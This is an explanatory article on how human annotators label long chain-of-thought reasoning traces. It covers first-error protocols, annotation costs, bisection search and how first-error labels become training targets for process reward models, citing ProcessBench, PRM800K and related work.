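# First-error and partial labeling of long chain-of-thought traces

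## Why long reasoning traces are expensive to grade

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard problem. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and a *trace* is all of the reasoning on one problem, up to the final answer. People grade traces to find where a model's reasoning fails, and to train and test other models that grade traces automatically. Grading is slow and often needs experts, so most projects pay for only part of the work, and first-error and partial labeling are ways of choosing which part.

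A *step* is the smallest unit of a trace that gets a label, usually a line or a paragraph. An *outcome label* is one judgment on the whole trace, usually whether its final answer is right. A *step label* records whether one step is correct in itself, while a *prefix label* records whether everything up to and including that step is free of error. Step and prefix labels can differ after the first error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution that arrives at x = 2 where x should be 3, and then applies valid algebra to the wrong number. Whether the later steps count as correct is open to argument, but every prefix label is negative from the mistake onward.

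A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step of a trace for correctness. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to reward correct steps when training another model.

### Why grade steps when a machine can check the answer

In much of mathematics and programming, outcome labels take very little effort to produce. A script compares the final answer with a known one or runs the program against test cases, so nobody has to read the output.

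A correct final answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning than one might hope. Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team had experts look for errors in solutions whose final answers were correct. They found a faulty step in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH. On two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. The solutions came from twelve open Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The more useful finding is that correct answers were weaker evidence of correct steps on harder problems.

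Some tasks have no short answer to compare. A proof, for example, is correct only if every step is correct. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade every step of 200 solutions from three leading models of that year to recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

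Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, because a proof checker verifies every line. However, the checker verifies only the finished proof, not the ordinary prose the model wrote while working it out.

### Why people do the grading

A PRM or a general-purpose model can also grade steps, at a small fraction of the price. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built from 3,400 solutions with expert labels, is the standard benchmark for measuring how well a model does this. The grader receives a problem and a solution split into steps, numbered from zero. It must return the number of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if there is none.

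ProcessBench scores a grader on two accuracies. The first is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the right step. The second is the share of error-free solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on error-free) ÷ (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on error-free)

The harmonic mean punishes lopsided graders. On the GSM8K problems, a small model named Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed 100% of the error-free solutions but found the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. An ordinary average would give it a respectable 57.8. Its F1 is 2 × 15.5 × 100 ÷ 115.5, or 26.8. A grader that returned −1 every time would average 50 and score zero. (Elsewhere in statistics, F1 usually combines precision and recall, so an F1 from another benchmark may not be comparable.)

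Pandit and colleagues used the same score on their olympiad solutions. GPT-5 scored 69.7, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Newer models may well do better, but *ReasoningFlow* (2026) points out that even the leading PRMs of this kind were never trained on errors in the long traces of reasoning models. Testing whether a newer grader has overcome the problem requires human labels, so people still have to read the traces, which have been getting longer.

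### How long the traces are

The solutions in ProcessBench are short, averaging between five and nine steps depending on the problem set. Reasoning models write far more because they try an approach, re-examine it, and try another. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from three such models in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 3,300 English words, and the longest is 13,246 tokens.

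Long reasoning traces contain too many steps for annotators to manage. *TRACES* (2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning early, counted about 117 steps per trace for one model on MATH problems and about 469 for another on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. He et al. therefore asked their annotators to judge *sections*, which are runs of consecutive steps that handle one sub-task. They split each trace into steps at its blank lines, had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, and then divided any section of more than 50 steps. The average trace had 16 sections, and the longest had 53.

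Trace lengths reported in 2026 vary widely. In the traces that *TRACE* (2026) used to test a method of scoring reasoning, average length ranged from 503 tokens for one model to 5,199 for another, which puts DeltaBench toward the long end of that range. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) ran three models at their highest reasoning effort on 200 difficult proof tasks in Lean. Median output ranged from 60,800 tokens to 114,000, and the model with the longest median hit the output limit on 71 tasks, so some of its outputs might otherwise have been longer. These tasks are unusually hard and the settings unusually generous, but 114,000 tokens is about 85,000 words, the length of a novel. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, which is too fast for mathematics, a DeltaBench trace takes about 14 minutes to read once and a 114,000-token output takes about six hours.

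### What the grading costs

He and colleagues put the average annotation cost at about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 for the whole set, and name cost as a reason the dataset would be hard to enlarge. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) spent two months and about $50,000 on 4,000 mathematics questions and 2,000 answers. That is a little over $8 for each item they kept, and the items are individual questions and answers, many at grade-school level, rather than long reasoning traces.

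Both prices look low compared with the rates AI companies now advertise for such work. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with typical pay between $35 and $150. The median covers every kind of AI training work, so a graduate mathematician may well cost more. At $50 an hour, $15 pays for 18 minutes, barely enough for one person to read a DeltaBench trace. He and colleagues assigned three annotators and two reviewers to each trace, so either they paid much less per hour or the $15 doesn't include all the labor.

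Some annotators are cheaper. *TRACER* (2026) reports paying trained annotators, who needed no more than an associate degree, 50 yuan (about $7) an hour, so $15 buys two hours of their work. Pay also varies widely within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform offering specialists in law, medicine and finance $300 an hour and another offering $24.

Hours are a steadier measure than dollars because wages vary. Pandit and colleagues report an average of 90 minutes to grade one olympiad solution and another 63 minutes to review it, with the longest taking up to four hours. For 200 solutions, that is about 510 hours. Each solution would cost about $128 at $50 an hour, or about $380 at $150 an hour. Less specialized material takes less time. *MAADBench* (2026) cites a project that labeled 184 AI agent traces at 27.5 minutes each, and estimates the cost at $9.20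 per trace, assuming a wage of $20 an hour.

### Where the time goes

Grading a trace involves five kinds of work, and only some of them grow with its length.

The grader first has to understand the problem. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and did not have to solve anything from scratch, yet they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, and both their speed and the quality of their labels suffered. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions. Liang and colleagues had annotators solve each question themselves before judging it. Where no reference solution exists, somebody has to write one, which also takes skill. In a jobRxiv advertisement titled *Mathematics Domain Expert*, Mercor seeks senior mathematicians to write such solutions and review model outputs. This preparation takes as long for a ten-line solution as for a ten-thousand-word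 trace.

Reading time grows roughly in proportion to a trace's length, but checking time does not. Pandit and colleagues instructed their graders to confirm, for every theorem a solution invokes, that its assumptions hold and that the solution applies its conclusion properly. When a model writes that the second case resembles the first, the grader must work out whether it does. The solutions average only about nine steps, which don't take 90 minutes to read, so on problems this hard most of the time must go to understanding and checking. A labeling scheme that lets people skip half the pages may therefore save much less than half the grading time.

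After finding an error, annotators may also have to document it. DeltaBench annotators gave the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction for every section with an error. Liang and colleagues asked for an error type and a written justification. ProcessBench asked its experts only for the error's location.

Last, almost every serious project pays to have each trace checked more than once. ProcessBench started with three experts per solution and went up to five when they disagreed. Liang and colleagues sent each label to two independent reviewers, and Pandit and colleagues put each solution through three rounds of review.

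In rough terms, then, the price of one graded trace is

w × k × (u + r + c + j)

where w is hourly pay, k is the number of people who work on the trace, and u, r, c and j are the hours that each spends on understanding, reading, checking and justifying. The formula overstates things a little, since a reviewer who starts from a colleague's labels is usually quicker than the first reader. It does make clear that a saving in one term leaves the others where they were.

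### Four ways to do less, and three uses for the result

DeltaBench is an example of *full labeling*, in which people judge every step or section. Four designs ask for less:

- The grader marks only the *first error*, the earliest step that the instructions count as wrong, and writes up no other.
- The grader stops there and leaves the rest of the trace unread.
- The grader does a *spot check*, judging a sampled passage instead of the whole trace.
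- The project uses *active selection*, in which a model's scores or its uncertainty decide which traces people grade at all.

A project can combine them. Combining the first two gives the usual *first-error protocol*, in which the person marks the first error, or reports that there is none, and does not judge anything after it.

Whether a saving is worthwhile depends on what the labels are for. Training a PRM, for example, requires many labels and a definite target for each step, so the designer has to decide what to do with the steps that nobody judged.

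Labels can also be used to build a benchmark. A few thousand may be enough, but they serve as the answer key, so a wrong label penalizes every grader that judges the step correctly. The traces don't have to be a representative sample. He et al. used automatic checks to find traces that probably contained errors and sent those to annotators, which is a sensible use of annotators' time when the goal is to test error-finding.

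The same choice would make a collection unsuitable for the third use, estimating how often a model errs. By the automatic checks, about 72% of the mathematics traces that He and colleagues generated reached a correct result, and the collection would leave out most of those. ProcessBench is also unsuitable for estimating error rates, because Zheng and colleagues drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The 759 flawed solutions among its 1,000 Omni-MATH cases therefore do not mean that models fail on three in four problems. An error-rate estimate needs traces drawn at random, or at least with known probabilities, from everything the model produced.

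## Stopping at the first error and the reading it saves

A labeler who follows the first-error protocol reads the problem, then reads the trace from the top, judging each step before reading the next. The labeler stops at the first step that counts as wrong under the instructions, or at the end of the trace if there is none.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a model's solution to a problem about a leaking boat. The boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet that its owner rows, and the model has to work out how much water is aboard when she reaches the shore. The first five lines correctly establish that the shore is 80 feet away and that the leak is two liters per ten feet. In the sixth line, which an annotator marked, the model divides two by ten and concludes that the boat takes on 0.2 liters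 for every ten feet, when 0.2 liters is the amount for one foot. A labeler who stops there doesn't have to make sense of the next four lines, in which the model treats the 0.2 as liters per second, multiplies it by 80 to get 1.6, and then gives a final answer of 16, which happens to be right.

A labeler can look for the first error by skimming, which may be quicker, or by judging every step up to it. Pandit and colleagues compared similar approaches in models, asking 23 of them either to name the first wrong step directly or to judge every step, with the first one judged wrong taken as the answer. Judging every step raised GPT-5's F1 score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. But only 12 of the 23 models improved, and one of the others fell from 45.2 to 33.6. They suspect that judging every step forces a closer look, which helps only a grader that can judge a step well.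 People may differ, but the result is a reason to have labelers enter a verdict on each step as they go.

Some errors, such as omissions, have no obvious location. Zheng and colleagues' instructions for ProcessBench list missing conditions or justifications as errors, along with wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts. In one proof that Pandit and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases and left one out. A reader going in order can't know that the case is missing until the proof moves on without it. Labeling instructions therefore have to specify whether the error belongs to the line that sets up the cases or the line that draws a conclusion from them. Otherwise, two careful labelers can find the same error and record different line numbers.

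### DeepMind's instruction

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected labels of this kind for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if the information in it was incorrect, or if the correct solution could no longer be reached "without undoing that step".

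The second condition catches steps that are true but lead the solution astray. It also makes labeling harder, because the labeler has to judge where the solution could still go as well as whether the step is correct. This extra judgment takes a moment for a word problem about pizzas, but it could be most of the work for an olympiad proof, because the labeler has to know which approaches can succeed.

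Uesato and colleagues used each mark to label every step in the solution. They labeled all the steps before the major mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect, which makes these prefix labels. After they removed unreliable data, 1,560 marked solutions to 530 problems gave 9,856 step labels, or a little over six per human judgment. The annotators could see the whole solution, however. The instruction gave them no reason to read past the mistake, but the paper doesn't describe anything that stopped them.

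### PRM800K and its two phases

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team built it from solutions to competition problems in the MATH dataset. Labelers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct and reasonable in context, with only computations that a person could easily verify. A positive step also had to make progress toward the solution. All other steps were negative, including those that were correct but unreasonable. The labelers knew the final answer but had no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them toward one approach.

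In phase 1 the labelers did not stop at errors. At each point in a solution, they rated each of several alternative next steps. The solution then continued from a positive step chosen at random, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. If all the alternatives were negative, the labeler could write a step.

Phase 1 labeling was cumbersome, and many of the alternatives were near-duplicates. Some solutions took one neutral step after another and made what Lightman and colleagues call "frustratingly slow progress", while others needed constant correction. Labelers spent a lot of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The phase produced about 40,000 step labels, or 5% of the dataset.

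For phase 2, Lightman and colleagues generated complete solutions in advance and ended each task at the first negative step. Labelers also rated some alternatives to the failed step, so not every label belongs to the original solution. Across both phases, the team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions and kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions after discarding quality checks and unfinished tasks. Phase 2 supplied 95% of the labels they kept, roughly 760,000.

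The two phases differ in a way that looks odd at first:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels (approximate) | 40,000 | 760,000 |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps that are correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

Most phase 2 solutions were wrong because the team deliberately picked solutions with wrong final answers, yet the labels on their steps were more often favorable. This is in large part because labelers stopped at the first error, so they rated a run of sound steps and one bad one, but none of the steps after it. In phase 1, by contrast, labelers rated rejected alternatives all the way through.

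The change from phase 1 to phase 2 doesn't show how much time stopping at the first error saved. Lightman and colleagues introduced the stopping rule at the same time as they dropped the alternatives at most steps and changed the mix of solutions, and they don't compare labeling times.

Ending the task early also made the data less useful as a benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues compared ProcessBench with earlier datasets, they counted only 90 usable test cases in PRM800K, all from phase 1. The phase 2 test solutions break off at the first error, so a grader could find it by always naming the last step. To avoid this problem, a project can let labelers stop reading at the first error, but it should keep the complete trace and show it to graders.

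### The reasons for stopping

Lightman and colleagues defend stopping at the first error partly on the grounds that it should take about as much work as labeling the outcome by hand. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for a mistake anyway. Someone who reads in order finds the earliest mistake first, and recording its location takes no extra effort. The argument doesn't quite fit their own project, since MATH problems come with answers that a script can check. They were thinking of harder domains, where they expected such answers to be unavailable.

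"Let's Verify Step by Step" also stopped labeling at the first error to keep its comparison fair. The paper tested whether a reward model learns more from step labels than from outcome labels. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right. For a flawed solution, both indicate that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Labeling later steps would have given the step labels still more information and made the comparison harder to interpret.

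Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error for a different reason: the correctness of a step after an error is hard to define, as in their example of valid algebra applied to a wrong value of x.

These are good reasons when a solution has eight lines and each line uses the one before. The argument that steps after an error have no clear label is much weaker for long traces, because a reasoning model may abandon one approach and begin another. Any section of the second attempt that uses nothing from the first can be judged right or wrong on its own. Even in short solutions, a convention can remove the ambiguity. Pandit and colleagues told their graders to count any step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect, and the graders judged all 1,860 steps, 780 of them incorrect. This convention requires someone to work out which later steps depend on the mistake.

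The argument about fair comparison also depends on solutions with good outcomes containing no errors. In a long trace, the model may correct an error and go on to solve the problem. The outcome label is then positive even though the first-error label marks a mistake, so the first-error label is no longer just the outcome label with a position added.

Saving reading is, if anything, a more important reason to stop at the first error when traces are longer, because there is more text after the error to leave unread.

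### How much reading stopping saves

The saving depends on n, the number of units (steps or sections) in a trace, and h, the chance that a unit contains an error when everything before it is sound. Suppose for now that h is the same for every unit.

The labeler always reads the first unit. The labeler reads the second only if the first was sound, which has probability 1 − h, and the third only if the first two were, which has probability (1 − h)². In general the chance of reading unit number i is (1 − h)^(i−1). Adding up these chances gives the average number of units read:

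1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^(n−1) = (1 − (1 − h)^n) ÷ h

Traces in DeltaBench average 16 sections, so n = 16 is a reasonable case. As an illustration, if h, the chance that a section contains an error when no earlier section does, is 0.1, then the share of traces with no error is (1 − h)^n = 0.9^16 ≈ 0.185. An annotator who stops at the first error would read an average of (1 − 0.185) ÷ 0.1, or about 8.1, of the 16 sections.

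That average of 8.1 sections includes traces with and without errors. In the 18.5% of traces with no error, the labeler reads all 16 sections, which contributes 0.185 × 16, or about 3.0, to the average. The other 81.5% contribute about 5.2, so the labeler reads an average of 5.2 ÷ 0.815, or about 6.4, sections in each flawed trace.

An error-free trace saves nothing because nothing short of reading to the end can show that it is free of errors. Fifteen sound sections don't guarantee the sixteenth. The protocol saves work only by giving the labeler permission to skip what comes after an error, and here there is no error for anything to come after. The saving therefore shrinks as models improve:

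| Chance of an error per section (h) | Error-free traces | Sections read, all traces | Sections read, flawed traces | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 4.9 | 4.5 | 70% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 8.1 | 6.4 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 11.2 | 7.4 | 30% |
| 0.02 | 72% | 13.8 | 8.1 | 14% |

If a model makes an error in one section out of fifty, a labeler who stops at the first error still has to do 86% of the reading. Even on traces that contain an error, stopping there saves only about half the reading, because rare errors are spread almost evenly over a trace and the first one is near the middle on average.

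The formula also implies that average reading never exceeds 1 ÷ h sections, however long the trace. When h is 0.1, that limit is ten sections. DeltaBench's longest trace has 53 sections, and the formula gives an average of just under ten for traces of that length. This assumes that h stays at 0.1, in which case fewer than one in 200 such traces would be free of errors. A model that regularly completes 53 sections without a mistake must have a much lower h, so its traces will take longer to grade.

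A project doesn't need to know h to predict its own saving. It can label a small pilot sample and note the share p of traces with an error and the average position m of the first error in them. The average reading is then

p × m + (1 − p) × n

where n is the average length of the error-free traces. This version assumes nothing about how errors are distributed, and it makes clear how much depends on the mix of traces. Someone collecting training data can choose mostly flawed traces, as Lightman and colleagues did in phase 2, and save on nearly all of them. ProcessBench was a less favorable case, because 1,179 of its 3,400 solutions turned out to have no error. An estimate of how often a strong model errs is the least favorable, since most of its random sample may be error-free.

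Labeling time falls by a smaller percentage than the number of sections read, because understanding the problem takes the same time wherever the labeler stops. If understanding the problem takes a third of the total time, cutting the rest by 49% cuts the total by 33%. Stopping can also save writing. A labeler who stops for good at the first error writes at most one explanation, whereas He and colleagues asked for one for every flawed section.

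### Where first errors actually fall

In real traces, h is not constant, though assuming it is makes the arithmetic easier. ProcessBench has some of the best evidence on where first errors occur, because several experts agreed on every position. Counting steps from zero, Zheng and colleagues report that a large proportion of first errors fall in steps 0 to 3 on GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 on the two olympiad-level sets.

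They describe these errors as early, which is true but slightly misleading, because the flawed GSM8K solutions average only 5.3 steps and the first four make up most of the solution. Early clustering alone is also no evidence against the formula. A constant h would produce many early errors too, since a later step can contain the first error only if every step before it is correct.

The range for the olympiad problems is more informative because the main cluster of first errors starts at the second step, whereas a constant h would make the first step the most likely place for one. This would make sense if models usually open by restating the problem or setting up notation, where there is little to get wrong. Pandit and colleagues found something similar in the proofs of three stronger models, which tended to begin well and go wrong after a few steps. Their counts include steps that are wrong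 only because of an earlier mistake, so they exaggerate how many errors originate in the middle, but this doesn't affect the finding that the openings are usually sound.

Stopping at the first error saves less reading when errors never occur in the opening sections. Suppose the first two of 16 sections never contain an error, and h is 0.1 in the remaining 14. The labeler reads 9.7 sections on average, compared with 8.1 when h is 0.1 in all 16, and the saving drops from 49% to 39%.

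The ProcessBench figures also allow a rough estimate of the saving on short solutions. If the average first error on Omni-MATH comes at the fourth step, the middle of the reported range, a labeler who stops there reads about 4.8 of 8.3 steps per solution. On GSM8K the same calculation gives 3.8 of 5.2. These estimates probably overstate the saving a little, because some first errors come later than the reported ranges. Even by these estimates, stopping saves only a step or two on a grade-school solution and three or four on an olympiad one. In a DeltaBench trace, where a section averages about 200 words, skipping half the sections saves about 1,600 words.

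In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the first error came earlier in solutions to harder problems. They located the first error in 22,000 flawed solutions and compared its relative position with the problem's difficulty, measured by how often models could solve it from scratch. They had suspected that models resemble people, who tend to go wrong early on hard problems and make calculation mistakes late on easy ones.

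This sample is much larger than ProcessBench, but a machine located the errors, using a method with known faults described in the next part of this section. The human labels in ProcessBench don't clearly confirm the pattern. First errors come at later step numbers on the olympiad problems than on GSM8K, but the solutions are also longer, and the reported ranges are too coarse to show whether the errors come earlier as a *fraction* of the solution.

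*seqBench* (2025) gives a cleaner test, using generated puzzles in which researchers can set the number of reasoning steps required. It records the first step at which a model breaks the rules. First errors came earlier in problems that required more steps and in problems padded with distracting facts. If h were constant, the chance that the first error comes at step three would be h × (1 − h)², whatever the length of the problem. The earlier errors on longer problems mean that h must rise with the length of the task. A project that measures h on easy problems will therefore underestimate the saving on hard ones.

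Finally, h depends on which model wrote the trace. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to grade the steps of solutions to olympiad-level physics problems, with half credit for partly correct steps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.6% of the available credit and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3.7%. These scores cover all steps, not only those up to the first error, so they can't be converted into values of h. But a model that scores 3.7% must usually make its first error almost immediately. A labeler who stops there would get through its solutions quickly, but would learn little beyond the fact that the model can't do the problems.

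The instructions to graders also affect h. Pandit and colleagues gave no credit for a claim without adequate support, so their graders would stop at a line that a more lenient project might let pass. A strict definition of error therefore saves more reading than a lenient one, even on identical traces. But the two definitions produce different labels, so the saving is not a reason to prefer the strict one.

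### Could a labeler search by halves?

Bisection is a faster way to find something in a long sequence than reading it in order. Programmers use it to find which change broke a program. They test the version in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat, which takes about ten tests for a thousand changes.

The same method can locate a first error, because once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. Suppose a trace of 16 sections has its first error in section 11. The first test shows that the prefix ending at section 8 is sound, so the error must come later. The next three tests show that the prefix ending at section 12 is flawed, the one ending at section 10 is sound, and the one ending at section 11 is flawed, so the first error is in section 11. This search wouldn't work with step labels, because a step that is correct in itself may come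 before or after the first error.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, an algorithm developed at Google that applies bisection without human labelers. To test a prefix, the algorithm has a language model continue the solution from that point to a final answer several times. Each continuation is a *rollout*. The algorithm treats the prefix as sound if at least one rollout reaches the known correct answer, and as very likely containing an error if none does. With k rollouts per test and M steps, testing every step takes k × M rollouts, while bisection takes about k × log₂ M. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way.

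Sun and colleagues measured the saving on 800 flawed solutions with an average length of about ten steps. Testing the steps in order and stopping at the first error took 4,204 tests, or 5.3 per solution. Bisection took 2,620, or 3.3 per solution. They then used their finding about difficulty to start the search earlier on hard problems and later on easy ones, which reduced the total only to 2,539. They point out that ten-step solutions leave little room for improvement. Judging by the 5.3 tests per solution, a labeler who reads in order and stops at the first error would save slightly less than half of the reading on flawed solutions of this kind.

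Rollouts can make a flawed prefix look correct. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the sixth step contains an obvious error, but the model continuing the solution repairs it and gets the right answer. OmegaPRM's rule would accept the flawed prefix and search for the error in the wrong half, and bisection never returns to a discarded half. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes no such false results. Sun and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a prefix passes only if the chance of success from that point is more than half of what it was at the start.

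Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error to limit cost and make a comparison fair. They did not test whether labels on later steps would have produced a better model. Both papers cite them for the view that finding the first error is enough to train a PRM, and Sun and colleagues incorrectly write that the earlier work had "shown" it.

Bisection doesn't save a person any reading if they judge prefixes in the ordinary way. A machine can test the first eight sections by writing a few continuations, without checking any of the eight, but a person has to check them. If all eight are sound, the labeler moves on to the ninth, just as when reading in order. If one is wrong, the labeler discovers this on reaching it, and the search is over. In the example with the error in section 11, either method takes eleven sections of reading. Jumping straight to section 8 doesn't help, because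 a person who hasn't read the first seven can't tell whether the numbers in it are right.

A person would need a way to test the midpoint without checking everything before it, and a reference solution sometimes provides one. In the boat problem, a labeler with a reference could see that the shore should be 80 feet away and that the boat should hold 16 liters. The fourth line of the model's solution has the right distance, but the ninth wrongly has 1.6 liters. These two quick comparisons correctly place the error in lines five through nine.

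The same solution also shows how this shortcut can fail. A labeler who began with the last line would find 16 liters, matching the reference, and might conclude that everything before it was sound. A correct intermediate result, like a correct final answer, is evidence of correct reasoning but not proof. The shortcut also requires the model to have taken roughly the same route as the reference and produced results that can be compared with it. That is plausible for long calculations and programs, where a labeler can inspect intermediate values. But a proof may have no such values, and an unfamiliar approach may share none with the reference.

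Neither Luo and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tried bisection with human labelers, though a trial would not be difficult to run. Two groups could grade the same flawed traces with the same reference solutions, one reading in order and the other first comparing intermediate results at the midpoint. Researchers would record how long each group took and how often it found the true first error. The traces should include some with correct results from faulty steps, because those are most likely to send the second group to the wrong half.

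## Turning a first-error label into training targets

A first-error label is a single number, but a PRM scores every step. To train the PRM, developers compare each score with a target, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, so they have to turn one label into many targets. The steps before the marked one get a 1, because the labeler accepted them, and the marked step gets a 0. The labeler didn't judge the later steps, and developers handle those in different ways.

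An example record in the *PRM800K* repository illustrates the problem. The task is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. In the first two of its 16 steps, the model plans to factor both numbers into primes and compare them. In step 3 it rewrites 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and so gets 2⁹ × 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ × 5⁵. Steps 4 to 13 correctly factor 20! without using step 3. Step 14 correctly states the rule for combining the two factorizations. Steps 15 and 16 apply the rule with the wrong factorization from step 3 and give 320,000 instead of the correct answer, 40,000.

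The labeler rated the first two steps neutral and step 3 negative, rated four alternatives to step 3, and finished in 4 minutes and 38 seconds. Steps 4 to 16 have no ratings.

### Truncation and cascade labeling

*Truncation* means training only on steps 1 to 3, which discards the other 13, including the ten sound steps that factor 20! and step 14. *Cascade labeling* keeps all 16 steps and automatically gives a 0 to step 3 and everything after it. Eleven of these targets are wrong as step labels, but they are all correct as prefix labels, because every prefix that reaches step 3 or beyond includes the mistake in step 3.

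The table compares both methods with full step labels and with an outcome label. The outcome-label targets follow Lightman and colleagues, who trained their outcome reward models (ORMs) to predict the same verdict at every point in a solution.

| Source of the targets | Steps 1–2 | Step 3 | Steps 4–14 | Steps 15–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First error, cascade | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
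| First error, truncation | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Full step labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A first-error label therefore rescues the two sound steps at the start, which an outcome label counts against the model. Only full labeling rescues the eleven in the middle. (Even then, a lenient labeler might accept step 16, where the multiplication is correct.)

Potato, an annotation tool, cascades labels by default. According to Potato's page *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the labeler clicks the first incorrect step and the software labels all the others, marking the later ones incorrect. The page recommends this mode to people who want fast labels and assume that an error is unrecoverable. In the alternative mode, the labeler rates each step independently. The page cites PRM800K as its model, although in phase 2 of PRM800K the labelers left the steps after the first error unrated and the software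 did not mark them incorrect.

A project that used the default can still truncate each record after its first negative label. The exported file also includes the mode the labeler used, which is worth keeping because a negative label filled in by the software looks the same as one from a person.

### Which steps enter the loss

PRMs usually train on the *binary cross-entropy* loss, a measure of how far the scores are from the targets. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, write it as a sum over only those steps that have labels. For a single trace it is

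L = −(1 ÷ |A|) × Σ [yₜ ln qₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − qₜ)], summed over the steps t in A

Here qₜ is the PRM's score for step t, yₜ is the target, A is the set of steps with a target, and |A| is the number of steps in A. A step with a target of 1 contributes −ln qₜ, and a step with a target of 0 contributes −ln(1 − qₜ). In the 20! record, A contains the first three steps under truncation and all 16 under cascade labeling.

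Suppose a PRM scored each step in that record on its own merits, giving 0.9 to the sound steps and 0.2 to steps 3, 15 and 16. Its loss under truncation would be (0.105 + 0.105 + 0.223) ÷ 3, or about 0.14. Under cascade labeling, each of the eleven sound steps after the error would add 2.30 to the sum, and the average would rise to 1.64. Nearly all of that loss comes from the 0.9 scores on those eleven steps. Training would push these scores down because the prefix contains an error, even though they are correct for the individual steps.

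A PRM that detects the mistake in step 3 can meet the cascade targets by keeping its scores low from then on. If it misses the mistake, it has no valid basis for giving a low score to a later, correct count of the multiples of 5. It may instead learn a shortcut, such as giving late steps low scores.

Cascade labeling also raises the share of negative targets in the training data. If traces have 16 sections and each section that follows a sound prefix has a 0.1 chance of an error, a trace has an average of 7.3 sections before its first error. Truncation adds an average of 0.8 negative targets to these 7.3 positive targets, so 10% of the targets are negative. Cascade labeling adds 8.7, so 54% are negative.

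### What the scores mean after training

The two methods also train the PRM to estimate different probabilities. Under truncation, all the steps before each labeled step are correct, so the PRM learns the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. Under cascade labeling, it learns the probability that all steps up to and including the current one are correct.

The choice between truncating labels at the first error and cascading them affects how developers should combine step scores into one score for a solution. Lightman and colleagues truncate and then multiply the scores, which is appropriate when each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are. If that probability is 0.9 for each of three steps, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³, or 0.73. A PRM trained on cascaded labels should give 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73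 for the same steps. The last score is already the probability that all three are correct. Multiplying the scores would give 0.53, which is too low because it counts the chance of an early error more than once.

Scoring a solution by the product of its step scores or by its lowest step score made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of the test problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score. They note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. This bias could matter more in traces with hundreds of steps.

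Scoring a solution by its last step alone is riskier when the PRM was trained on traces truncated after the first error. In a flawed solution, the last step usually comes after the first error, and the PRM was not trained on such steps. It may give the error a low score and a tidy conclusion a high one.

Comparing the two methods directly would require no new labeling, since both sets of targets come from the same marked positions, but the existing results don't include such a comparison. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K's own ratings, which for most of the dataset amounts to truncation, and it averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, cascaded labels from the same dataset and report a result close to 64. But they also used a newer base model and rebalanced the data, so the difference can't be attributed to cascading.

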